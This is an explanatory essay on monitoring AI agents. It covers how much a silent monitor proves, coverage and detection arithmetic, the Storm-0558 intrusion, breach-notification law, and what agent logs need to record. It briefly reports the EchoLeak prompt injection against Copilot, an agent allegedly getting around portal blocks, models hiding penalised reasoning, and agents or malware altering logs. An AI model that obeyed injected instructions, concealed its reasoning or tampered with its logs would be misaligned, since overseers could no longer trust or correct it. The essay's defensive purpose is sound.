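# Monitoring AI agents in real time: telling harmless access from misuse

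## What a silent monitor proves

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or calling web services, to complete a task it has been given. It repeatedly issues a command, gets the result, and uses that result to choose the next command. One run can include hundreds of commands with nobody watching. Companies use agents to write and test software, search documents, maintain servers and look for security flaws, and much of this work requires real passwords, real databases and an internet connection.

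Unauthorised access means that an agent, or a person using one, reaches a system, account, model or file without permission, whatever happens afterwards. Misuse means using that access to cause harm or for a forbidden purpose, such as taking data, changing systems or preparing an attack. After an incident, the organisation often announces that it has found no evidence of misuse. This may mean that no misuse happened, as most readers will assume, or that nobody kept the records that would have shown it.

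Those records are mainly logs and transcripts. A log is a computer system's time-stamped record of events. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including its instructions, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. A monitor checks these records for problems. It can be a list of fixed rules, a second AI model, a human analyst or, more often, a mix of these. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, soon enough to stop it, while retrospective review searches the stored records afterwards.

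### Why harmless and harmful access look alike

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly sales report keeps failing. The agent opens a configuration file, finds a database password in it, logs in, copies a table of customers into a scratch folder and runs some tests on the copy. Now suppose a thief sets an agent to steal customer records, and it takes the same steps up to copying the table. The two logs could match line for line up to that point. The password is valid, so the login check passes, and the tools are ones that administrators use every day. The two cases differ in who gave permission and what the copy is for, which a list of commands doesn't show.

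Query speed used to help distinguish misuse from harmless access. A thousand database queries in a minute pointed to a script rather than a person, and a script running at three in the morning was worth investigating. In a company that runs its own agents, that rate is normal. Transcripts make misuse easier to identify because they contain the agent's instructions and sometimes its reasoning, but only whoever runs the agent has them. The owner of the system the agent accesses has only that system's logs.

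The same access can be interpreted in very different ways. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around blocks after the portal repeatedly refused its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported a more innocent possibility. Archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have just followed the site's directions. The agent ends up with the same files in both accounts. A full record of the requests and refusals might show which is right, but as of late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

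### Access, misuse, and whether it is over

An investigator has to determine whether there was access, whether there was misuse, and whether it is over. People often treat these as one question, but each needs different records.

Login records and network logs provide evidence about access. Under European law, unauthorised access to personal data is enough for a breach, and nobody has to show that the intruder did anything with the data. *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (European Data Protection Board, 2021) uses the General Data Protection Regulation's definition, which covers unauthorised "access to" personal data as well as its loss, alteration or disclosure.

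To determine whether access was misused, an investigator needs records of the files opened, settings changed and data sent out after entry. An organisation with complete login records but no record of outgoing traffic can identify who logged in without knowing what data, if any, they took.

Whether the incident is over depends on what the intruder still has or left behind, such as a working password or a running program. Finding no misuse up to Monday doesn't rule out misuse on Tuesday if the password still works. There are separate tests for containment, meaning that the incident has stopped spreading or continuing.

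In the Medicare case, OpenAI said publicly that its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That statement is about how far the access went, not what happened to the files the model did reach or whether the records OpenAI reviewed were complete.

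### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The usual warning about a silent monitor is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) used that warning as the title of a paper aimed at doctors who read an inconclusive trial as proof that two treatments work equally well. Their worst example was a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800. If the difference they were looking for was real, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. It didn't produce one, and the researchers declared the treatments equally effective, even though their margin of error allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

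Altman and Bland advise that when we are told there is "no evidence" of something, we should first ask whether this means there is no information at all. Their advice applies to computer security with little change.

Taken literally, though, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong. If a working smoke alarm stays quiet, that is a fairly good reason to think the kitchen is not on fire. The philosopher Elliott Sober put the point in terms of probability in a 2009 paper that uses missing fossils among its examples. Failing to find something is strong evidence against it if a search would very likely have found it, but almost no evidence if the search would probably have missed it anyway. On this view the slogan is strictly false, but people keep using it because the evidence of absence is often too weak to bother with.

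How much a silent monitor proves depends on how likely it was to catch misuse if there was any. That likelihood depends on coverage and the detection rate. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that the organisation recorded and examined, so logs that nobody read do not count. The detection rate is the share of real misuse within the covered activity that the monitor flags. The chance that a given piece of misuse raises an alarm is coverage multiplied by the detection rate.

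### The arithmetic of silence

Let p be the chance of misuse before anyone looks at the monitor, c the coverage and s the detection rate. Assume for now that harmless cases never raise an alarm. Then, by Bayes' rule, the chance of misuse after the monitor has stayed silent is

p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of unauthorised access and p is 20%, so 200 involve misuse and 800 do not. If coverage is 0.5 and the detection rate is 0.9, the monitor covers 100 of the 200 misuse cases and flags 90 of them. It does not flag the other 110 or any of the 800 harmless cases. When the monitor is silent, the probability of misuse is therefore 110 in 910, or about 12%.

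| Coverage (c) | Detection rate (s) | Misuse missed, out of 200 | Chance of misuse after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 200 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 110 | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 2.4% |

With no coverage, a silent monitor leaves the probability of misuse at 20%. With coverage and detection rate both at 0.95, silence lowers it to about 2.4%. The middle rows are perhaps more useful for budgeting, because they show that money spent on a better detector is mostly wasted when coverage is poor. A perfect detector that sees half the activity lowers the probability only to 11.1%, barely better than the imperfect detector at the same coverage. Extending the imperfect detector to 95% of the activity lowers it to 3.5%.

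A second review of the same logs also helps little. Suppose the investigator with half coverage orders an independent review that catches nine in ten of whatever the first missed. The detection rate rises to 0.99. If this review also finds nothing, the chance of misuse falls only from 12.1% to 11.2%. An equally good search of a different source of records, with blind spots unrelated to those of the first, would have lowered it to 7%.

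Other fields have used this formula for years. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) sets it out for managers who have stopped finding rats on an island and must decide whether the rats are gone. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to polio in Nigeria. Both papers assume there are no false alarms, which epidemiologists can justify because they follow up every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that the assumption may be unreasonable where nobody does confirmatory tests. A security team that closes alerts without reading them is in that position, and needs a separate calculation to account for false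 alarms.

The polio work also shows that a detection rate depends on a chain of steps. For surveillance of paralysed children to pick up one infection, the infection must cause paralysis (about 1 in 200 do), the family must reach a health worker who reports the case, the worker must collect a usable sample, and the laboratory must find the virus in it. With the study's central estimates and a perfect record on samples, roughly one infection in 230 is detected this way. Testing wastewater adds a second chain. For an agent incident to be detected, the system must log the action, the log must survive, somebody must examine it, the monitor must flag it, and a person must take the flag seriously. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, the overall chance of detection is only 59%.

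Nigeria's polio surveillance offered a rare chance to test how much a silence proves. From July 2014 the country went 23 months without detecting wild poliovirus. Nightingale and colleagues calculate that this silence justified an 85% probability that the virus had gone, but it was detected again in July 2016, in the north-eastern state of Borno. By August 2020, after another four years of silence, their figure had reached 98%, and this time certification followed. An 85% probability leaves room for being wrong, so the virus's return does not necessarily mean the model failed. An earlier model did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave an 84% probability that the virus had gone, but it also put the chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015, if the virus was still present, at more than 99%. No case was detected in that time, although the virus was still present. That modelling team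 had made only a crude allowance for imperfect surveillance, and overestimating the chance of detection is the easiest way to make a silence look like proof.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that misuse is spread evenly over the activity. An intruder may stay in unmonitored places, deliberately or by luck, and then 95% coverage of all activity could amount to 50% coverage of the activity that matters. With a detection rate of 0.95, the chance of misuse after silence would then be 11.6%, not the 2.4% the organisation believed. Rats pose a milder version of this problem because some of them avoid traps. Ramsey and colleagues recommend mixing detection methods, including ones that need no contact with the animal, and putting the most effort where survivors are most likely to be. For an organisation, a single coverage percentage is close to meaningless without a description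 of what went unmonitored, since that could include the server with the customer database.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of misuse. Bulk copying of a database is far easier to notice than the reading of a single file. Ramsey and colleagues fix in advance what the search has to be able to find, generally the last surviving animal, since finding one animal among many proves little about finding the only one left. Likewise, an organisation that wants to say there was no misuse at all needs the detection rate for the smallest misuse that would matter, because a rate measured on large, obvious thefts supports only the claim that no theft of that kind took place.

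The formula also leaves out time. Detection delay is the time from the first harmful or forbidden action to the moment someone responsible recognises it. If a kind of misuse usually takes a month to surface, silence on the third day is almost no evidence that it hasn't happened, but silence after three months may be strong evidence. Delay also limits how much harm detection can prevent. An agent that issues two commands a second gets through 1,200 in ten minutes, so a monitor that catches everything by the next morning can score perfectly on detection and prevent nothing. In the Medicare case, EconoTimes reports that the access happened on 18 June and that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that administers the scheme, on 10 September. Those 84 days include both OpenAI's detection delay and the time it then took to tell anyone, and the two dates don't show how long each took.

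A worse problem is that the monitor may not have been working. The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, is a well-documented example. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. The French accident investigators later called in Stone, Keller and colleagues, who had to decide how much weight to give that silence (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9, because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches, and gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was then 0.92 if the two survived or failed independently and 0.72 if they survived or failed together, and the team settled on 0.77.

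The wreck lay inside the area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later connected one recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal. Both beacons had probably failed on impact. The search succeeded because Stone and colleagues had never set the probability of the searched area to zero, and because their doubts about the beacons led them to draw a second map that assumed both were dead. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and the 2011 expedition found it within a week. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observed that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as already searched and therefore empty. He also cautioned that the method accounts only for the uncertainties that somebody decided to include.

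A break-in can disable the logs that should record it, just as a crash can break the beacons that should locate the wreck. The European Data Protection Board warns that sophisticated malware can edit log files, so that unless copies of the logs go to a separate central server, a missing entry does not prove that no data left. In such a case the monitor is most likely to fail when there is something to find, so a detection rate measured when no break-in is under way will be too high.

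Stone and colleagues dealt with this sort of doubt by simply giving it a probability. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris. The team thought this so unlikely that they put a 70% chance on the search having been ineffective for reasons they did not know. An investigator can do the same with a monitor. If there is a 10% chance that it was not working, the 2.4% in the table becomes 4.5%.

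The prior, p, is the hardest number to defend. Ramsey and colleagues list expert opinion, results from similar past programmes and simulation as possible sources. But agent incidents have a short history and do not much resemble each other, and a rate that held for last year's model may not hold for its successor. The result still depends heavily on p. With half coverage and a detection rate of 0.9, a prior of 2% falls to 1.1% after silence, and a prior of 50% falls to 35%. An organisation that starts at 2% and examines nothing stays at 2%, below the sceptic with excellent monitoring, only because it trusted its agent from the start. It therefore seems better for an organisation to publish its coverage and detection rate, with the reasons for them, and let readers supply their own p.

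### What an investigator can conclude

The conclusion that misuse occurred is the only one that doesn't require good coverage, because a single confirmed record of stolen data is enough to establish it. If coverage is poor, though, the monitor may have missed other thefts.

An investigator may also have found no misuse in records good enough to have shown it. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines give an invented example modelled on typical cases. Criminals encrypt a small manufacturer's files and demand a ransom. The company's logs cover all data leaving its network and show no outward flow during the attack. The files were also already encrypted with a key that the attackers never got. In the example, the investigators establish "with certainty" that no data left. That is more than logs can support, since the same guidelines say companies should consider theft that leaves no trace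 in them. But the conclusion is sound for practical purposes, and the company's own encryption supports it independently of the logs.

Ramsey and colleagues describe two kinds of rule for deciding when to stop searching. One sets a threshold, often 95% or 99% confidence that nothing is left, which is easy to explain but arbitrary. With a prior of 20%, lowering the chance of misuse to 5% requires a cs (coverage times detection rate) of 0.79. Lowering it to 1% requires 0.96, or about 0.98 each if the two are equal. The other rule weighs the cost of further searching against the expected cost of being wrong. Under that rule, a hospital would have to search much more thoroughly than the owner of a website of published statistics, which seems right.

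The remaining conclusion is that the investigator cannot determine whether there was misuse. Organisations rarely say this, because "no evidence of misuse" is also literally true and sounds better. The board's guidelines describe an employment agency whose website carried malicious code for a month before anyone discovered it. The code could erase the history of what it had taken, so the agency can say only that the 213 exposed job applications are "possibly affected". In another case with this kind of uncertainty, the board tells the organisation to consider the worse scenario and assess the risk accordingly.

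## Before 2025: missing logs and "no evidence" in computer security

Long before companies ran AI agents, security teams had to judge what it meant when their monitors showed nothing. Perhaps the best-documented case is the theft of US government email from Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023. The intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese government, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Most of the public record comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents.

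### The log that revealed Storm-0558

The intruders had a stolen signing key. Microsoft uses such keys to sign tokens, which show a mail server that a user has already logged in. With the key, the intruders could forge tokens, and Microsoft's mail service accepted them as coming from valid users.

State Department analysts detected the intrusion through MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. They had used it to list the applications that normally accessed the department's mailboxes and what each one usually did. They then wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when activity departed from that pattern. On 15 June they noticed odd access to the mail system, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts rated the alerts as moderate but still investigated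 and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they knew that an intruder had been in six of the department's email accounts, and they later found seven more.

Few if any of the other victims had this log, because Microsoft sold access to it as part of a premium licence. Buying the licence would not have been enough. The board heard that the log is so large that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department had bought the licence and then built a detector from three years' experience of strange mailbox activity.

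The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later reproduced the theft as far as it could without the stolen key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. An organisation that had kept the log, searched it for the same pattern and found nothing would therefore have strong reason to think this group had not taken its email.

### What the other victims could not find out

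Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim, and at first dated the theft to 21 June. Microsoft later supplied audit logs in which the first access was on 6 June. Commerce wanted to make its own assessment, so Microsoft switched on the premium logging, but this recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft had never collected the earlier records because Commerce did not have the licence at the time. Microsoft shared parts of some other logs, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the gaps limited what Commerce could establish. British victims also lacked the premium logs, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

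The intruders' first known access was on 15 May, a month before anyone noticed, and they could reach some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The board heard that they may have started earlier, because the published date was based on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft's logs for May give some support to its date, since they show the first malicious activity a few days after the group had set up its servers. But a start date about one retention period before discovery is suspect, because an investigator would see the same thing if the older logs had expired.

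Microsoft had better evidence that the intrusion had ended. It cancelled the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. The group would have had little reason to do that if the key still worked. Microsoft could also use the key to identify the intruders' activity very accurately, because its own systems no longer signed anything with it and every token signed with it therefore came from the intruders.

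Microsoft could not work out how the group had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably been in a file saved when a system crashed, and that the group had reached the file in 2021 through an engineer's account, although it had no logs showing the theft. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash file containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. The board objected that customers had meanwhile relied on the explanation to judge whether Microsoft's cloud was safe. When the board finished its review, it was still unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

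In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. Microsoft also extended the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist who expected standard customers to wait until September 2024 for the log used to detect Storm-0558. US government customers on a standard licence got it in February 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. Two logs that record what someone searched for remained off by default, although Microsoft describes them as critical for capturing intruders' behaviour.

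The board recommended that cloud companies go further and log every access to customers' business data, including access by the companies themselves, and let customers see those logs free of charge for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommended keeping the access logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

### How often investigators cannot tell

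Storm-0558 was an unusually capable group, but missing records are common in ordinary intrusions too. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, based its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The company doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so the report's figures still describe mostly conventional attacks. They also describe Mandiant's clients, not attacks worldwide, as SecurityWeek noted of the previous edition.

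| Mandiant's investigations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detected the intrusion itself | 43% | 52% |
| Outside body, such as the police, told the victim | 43% | 34% |
| Attacker told the victim, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 14% |
| Median time before detection | 11 days | 14 days |
| Investigators found evidence of data theft | 37% | 40% |

Outsiders are still the first to warn the victim in almost half of cases, down from 94% in 2011. In 2025, intrusions went undetected for a median of 9 days when the victim noticed first and 25 days when an outsider did. The median for espionage was 122 days.

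The true delays are probably longer. Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody discovered, and it measures from the first evidence of malicious activity, so an intrusion looks shorter if the oldest logs have expired. Even so, 11.6% of the intrusions in 2025 were more than six months old when detected. A company that keeps logs for 180 days would have lost the logs from the start of about one in nine intrusions.

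Espionage cases are worse. Intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average before discovery, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money. Even 360 days of logs would not cover the average case. Mandiant warns that once the logs are gone, evidence of how the intruder got in probably won't exist, which makes it hard to trust the clean-up. Organisations that cannot measure what they lost may be "forced to assume the worst".

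Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) says that investigators could not determine how the intruder got in for 34% of intrusions in 2024, and suggests that poor logging and detection may be part of the reason. No equally clear figure exists for how often investigators cannot tell what an intruder took. Mandiant found no evidence of theft in 60% of cases in 2025. It labels these cases "no observed data theft", which rightly leaves open whether the victims' records could have shown a loss.

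The security company Sophos (2023) found that logs were missing in nearly 42% of the cases it studied from January 2022 to mid-2023. In 82% of those, or about a third of all cases, the attackers had disabled or wiped the logs, so the worry that attackers may destroy the evidence of a break-in is a practical one.

The other cause of missing logs is neglect. According to VSDaily's *Sophos report warns identity-based attacks now drive two-thirds of major cyber incidents*, logs missing because of short retention doubled in a year, mainly because of firewalls that kept records for seven days or even 24 hours. Sophos's median time before detection was three days, compared with Mandiant's 14. The gap probably reflects different clients, since some of Sophos's cases come from organisations that pay outside analysts to watch their systems.

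A shorter delay helps only if it is shorter than the time an attacker needs. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. In *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post introducing Mandiant's figures, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An analyst who waited a few hours to check a minor alert could once have been in time. Kutscher now advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

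### "No evidence of misuse" in letters to victims

Companies tell the people whose data is at risk little about this uncertainty. *You ‘Might’ Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 data breach notices that companies had sent to consumers, drawn at random from 326 filed with Maryland's attorney general in the first half of 2018. In 64 of the 161 (40%), the company said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. In 70%, it used words such as "may" or "potentially", often leaving it unclear whether the reader was affected. Only 14% stated plainly that the breach had exposed the reader's data.

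"Misuse" has a narrower meaning in these letters than in a security investigation. It usually refers to what happens after a theft, such as identity fraud, and not to the theft itself. If a criminal uses a stolen social security number to take out a loan, the evidence is at a bank, and the company won't find it in its own logs. One medical practice wrote that it had received "no reports" of misuse. A patient would have to notice the fraud, connect it to that practice and get in touch, and the letter could easily be sent before then.

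Some of the wording goes further. A financial company said it had no evidence that the reader's information "has been or is likely to be misused". A lack of evidence about the past has become a forecast, although stolen data can stay useful to criminals for years. Another 36% of the notices gave no date for the breach, so their readers could not tell whether "no evidence" covered three days or six months. (Some notices, of course, did both.)

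Zou and colleagues accept that the claims may be accurate, but argue that they play down the risk unless the company also warns that misuse could come later. Their study used only the letters, so it could not distinguish companies that had searched good records from those that had none. Some of the 64 companies may have had strong grounds for reassurance. If so, they could have helped readers by saying which records they had searched and what period these covered.

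*An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability* compared 512 breaches at 281 US companies between 2012 and 2015. Letters about more severe breaches were longer and harder to read, and they contained fewer numbers. Complicated incidents may take more explaining, but that would not account for the letters having fewer numbers.

### Who has to prove what

Someone has to bear the risk when the records cannot settle the matter. US health privacy law puts it on the organisation that held the data. The rule is in section 164.402 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses health information in a way the law doesn't permit, the law presumes a breach. The organisation can escape the presumption only by showing a low probability that the incident compromised the information. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

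- what kind of information it was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who used the information or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

There are a few exceptions, such as when an employee opens the wrong record in good faith while doing their job. The Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rule, illustrates the third factor with a stolen laptop that the owner gets back. If a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the organisation can conclude that nobody acquired them, but without an examination it has no evidence of this.

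From 2009 until it changed the rule in 2013, the department counted an incident as a breach only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. It dropped this test partly because some organisations had read it as setting a higher threshold than the department intended. Australia's privacy law still uses a harm test, under which organisations must notify people if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is likely. An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it.

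The two rules differ most when logs are missing. A hospital with no record of what an intruder opened will struggle to show a low probability of compromise, so under the US rule it has to notify its patients, which is expensive. Under a harm test, the same hospital might decide that nothing points to serious harm and not notify them, so bad logging can save it money. This seems to me the best argument for the presumption, since only the hospital could have kept the records.

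A harm test doesn't always favor an organization that knows little about a breach, though, because an assessor can infer likely harm from the kind of data and the kind of intruder. For example, it would probably be enough to know that criminals had obtained a set of medical records.

The argument for a harm test is that needless warnings burden the people who receive them. If 200 in 1,000 cases involve misuse, as in the earlier example, and organisations without records send a warning every time, 800 of the warnings concern harmless access. The people who get those 800 may worry for nothing and spend time dealing with the notice. The median notice in the Maryland sample took more than six minutes to read and recommended eight protective steps. If most letters concern harmless incidents, people may also stop reading the ones about misuse.

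There is plenty of evidence that people ignore warnings. Zou and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 32% of respondents said they did nothing after a breach notice. Some Storm-0558 victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his warning looked fraudulent but changed his password anyway. He learned what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

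It is much less clear that too many warnings are the cause. Interviews after the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax pointed to other reasons: people underestimated their own risk, didn't know what they could do, or put off acting until something went wrong. Other research that Zou and colleagues cite found that people were more likely to sign up for fraud protection when they had clear evidence that a breach had affected them. That suggests vague letters are part of the problem, and better logs would allow more specific ones. Notification seems to do some good, since a 2011 analysis found that US notification laws had reduced identity theft by 6.1%, but that analysis did not compare a presumption of breach with a harm test.

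European law offers a compromise by setting a lower threshold for telling regulators about a breach than for telling the people affected. An organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk to people is unlikely, but it must tell the people themselves only if the risk is likely to be high. This helps when logs are poor, because a regulator can ask which records the organisation searched and what was missing from them, which a patient notified by letter cannot easily do. Reporting a false alarm only to the regulator also avoids frightening patients.

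## 2025 to April 2026: first records of agent activity, and the Claude Mythos access

Knowing which records an organisation searched helps only if somebody knows which records it should have kept. In the Storm-0558 case, one mailbox log was enough to answer most of the questions. In 2025 there was no agreed list of records to keep for AI agents, although companies were already giving agents passwords and leaving them to work alone.

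In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out one of the first methods for investigating incidents involving AI agents. They borrowed from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, beyond the pilot's last mistake. The chain behind an agent incident may begin with how the developer built the agent. It may also include the circumstances of the run, such as the tools available or a misleading web page, and an error along the way, such as misreading an instruction. For each possible cause, they ask which record would help confirm it or rule it out. Public databases of AI incidents are little help because they depend on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include an agent's reasoning or browsing history.

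Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Outside researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Nobody can tell from the public notices why Copilot complied. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from its user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway. A developer might fix those two faults differently, but would need Microsoft's own logs to find out which one occurred.

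Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers. Papers from 2026 add more on permissions, agents that start other agents, and protecting the log from the agent.

### One run, entry by entry

Take the earlier example of the engineer whose agent investigates a failing sales report. A full log of that run might look like this:

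| Time | Run | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | 7731 | Engineer's account starts the agent "report-fixer", model version of 3 March. Instruction: find out why the sales report fails, and don't change the database |
| 02:14:31 | 7731 | Reads a configuration file. Result: database address and password (masked) |
| 02:14:52 | 7731 | Reasoning: one badly formed customer record may be stopping the report, so test a copy of the table |
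| 02:15:03 | 7731 | Logs in to the database as the reporting service. Access rule 12 allows this service to read only |
| 02:15:10 | 7731 | Copies the customer table to a scratch folder. Result: 48,210 rows |
| 02:16:40 | 7732 | Starts as a helper to run 7731, to test the copy |
| 02:18:55 | 7732 | Sends 2 kilobytes to the company's ticket system: a row number and an error message |
| 02:19:05 | 7732 | Deletes the copy. Result: folder empty |

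Anyone who read all eight entries would probably conclude that the access was harmless. Removing any one kind of information would weaken that conclusion.

If the log named only the engineer's account, nobody could tell whether the engineer or the agent had copied the table, because agents often work under their user's account. If it named only the agent, nobody would know whom to ask why the agent was run. Identity is harder to trace when agents delegate work to each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of one agent asking another to delete a file, which leaves it unclear who is accountable. It recommends logging the caller's verified identity every time.

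The model version matters to an investigator repeating a run. Model companies update their products without notice, so the agent that behaves well on Thursday may not be the one that ran on Monday. *NovaFabric* (2026), a description of a recording tool by its makers, calls a second run a new experiment, not a reproduction. The makers have a product to promote, but they are right about this. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the run's random seeds and other settings, and a log of changes between versions.

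An investigator can't judge a run without knowing the agent's instructions. Deleting the copy was fine under "don't change the database" but would have violated "don't delete anything". Web pages and emails that the agent reads can also contain instructions, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, want a record of where each retrieved document came from, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the text. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's memory to what should be recorded. Some agents save notes for later runs, so an agent may act oddly on Friday because of a note it saved on Monday and has since overwritten.

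The arguments and results of tool calls matter most for deciding whether anyone took data. If the entry for 02:15:10 recorded only "database query", the agent might have read one row or all 48,210. If the entry for 02:18:55 recorded only "network request", the agent might have sent an error message or the whole table. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable, and measures the two properties separately. The coverage score is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the recoverability score reflects whether each recorded action has enough detail to reconstruct it.

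A company that reports only the first score can greatly overstate the evidence that no misuse occurred. Suppose it records 95% of its agents' actions but keeps the arguments and results for only 60% of those. A search for stolen data can then examine only 57% of the activity. With a detection rate of 0.9 and the earlier 20% prior, the chance of misuse after the search finds nothing is 10.9%, but a company that counted every logged action as covered would calculate 3.5%. This mistake is easy to make with a log like the sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which has twelve fields, including the caller, the permissions and the outcome, but none for the arguments or the returned data.

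The sample log doesn't record enough about permissions. Access rule 12 covers the reporting service, and the agent had found that service's password in a file. The log shows that the database was right to accept the login, but not that anyone had given the agent permission to log in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of permission at the time of each call, along with the decision of whatever software checked it, because someone may have changed the permissions by the time they are looked up. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a logged confirmation from a grant tied to the exact action. For example, an engineer who clicked "yes" to reading the database may not have agreed to a copy of every customer record. The same paper points out that the agent often records its own approvals, which makes them poor evidence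 on their own.

Only the reasoning entry gives a purpose for the copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to also log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Investigators should still be wary of this field. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning does not always match the process behind a model's actions, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. In the sales report run, the reasoning deserves some trust because it fits the later entries, which show that the helper tested the copy, sent a short error message and cleaned up.

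Those later entries belong to run 7732, and only the link to run 7731 connects them to the engineer's request. Without that link, someone reading the logs would see one agent copy 48,210 customer records and stop, then an unexplained program delete them four minutes later. When the two agents belong to different companies, somebody has to keep the link intact across both sets of logs. The Singapore Consensus assigns that job to the operator of the software that distributes the tasks.

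Inaccurate clocks can do as much damage. Suppose the database's clock runs two minutes slow. Its log would then show the login at 02:13:03, about a minute before the run began. An investigator comparing the two logs could reasonably conclude that the agent was innocent and someone else had the password.

Logs are of little use if the agent can edit them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their logs in a simple file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite, although operating systems have long had ways to protect their own logs. One remedy is storage that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. Another is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the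 cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that can resist tampering by the agent systems.

A hash chain protects only the entries already in the log. If the agent's software never recorded the copying of the table, the chain would be unbroken but the log would be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log. Where a second record exists, such as the database's log or a record of network traffic, comparing the two is probably the best way to check that the agent's log is complete.

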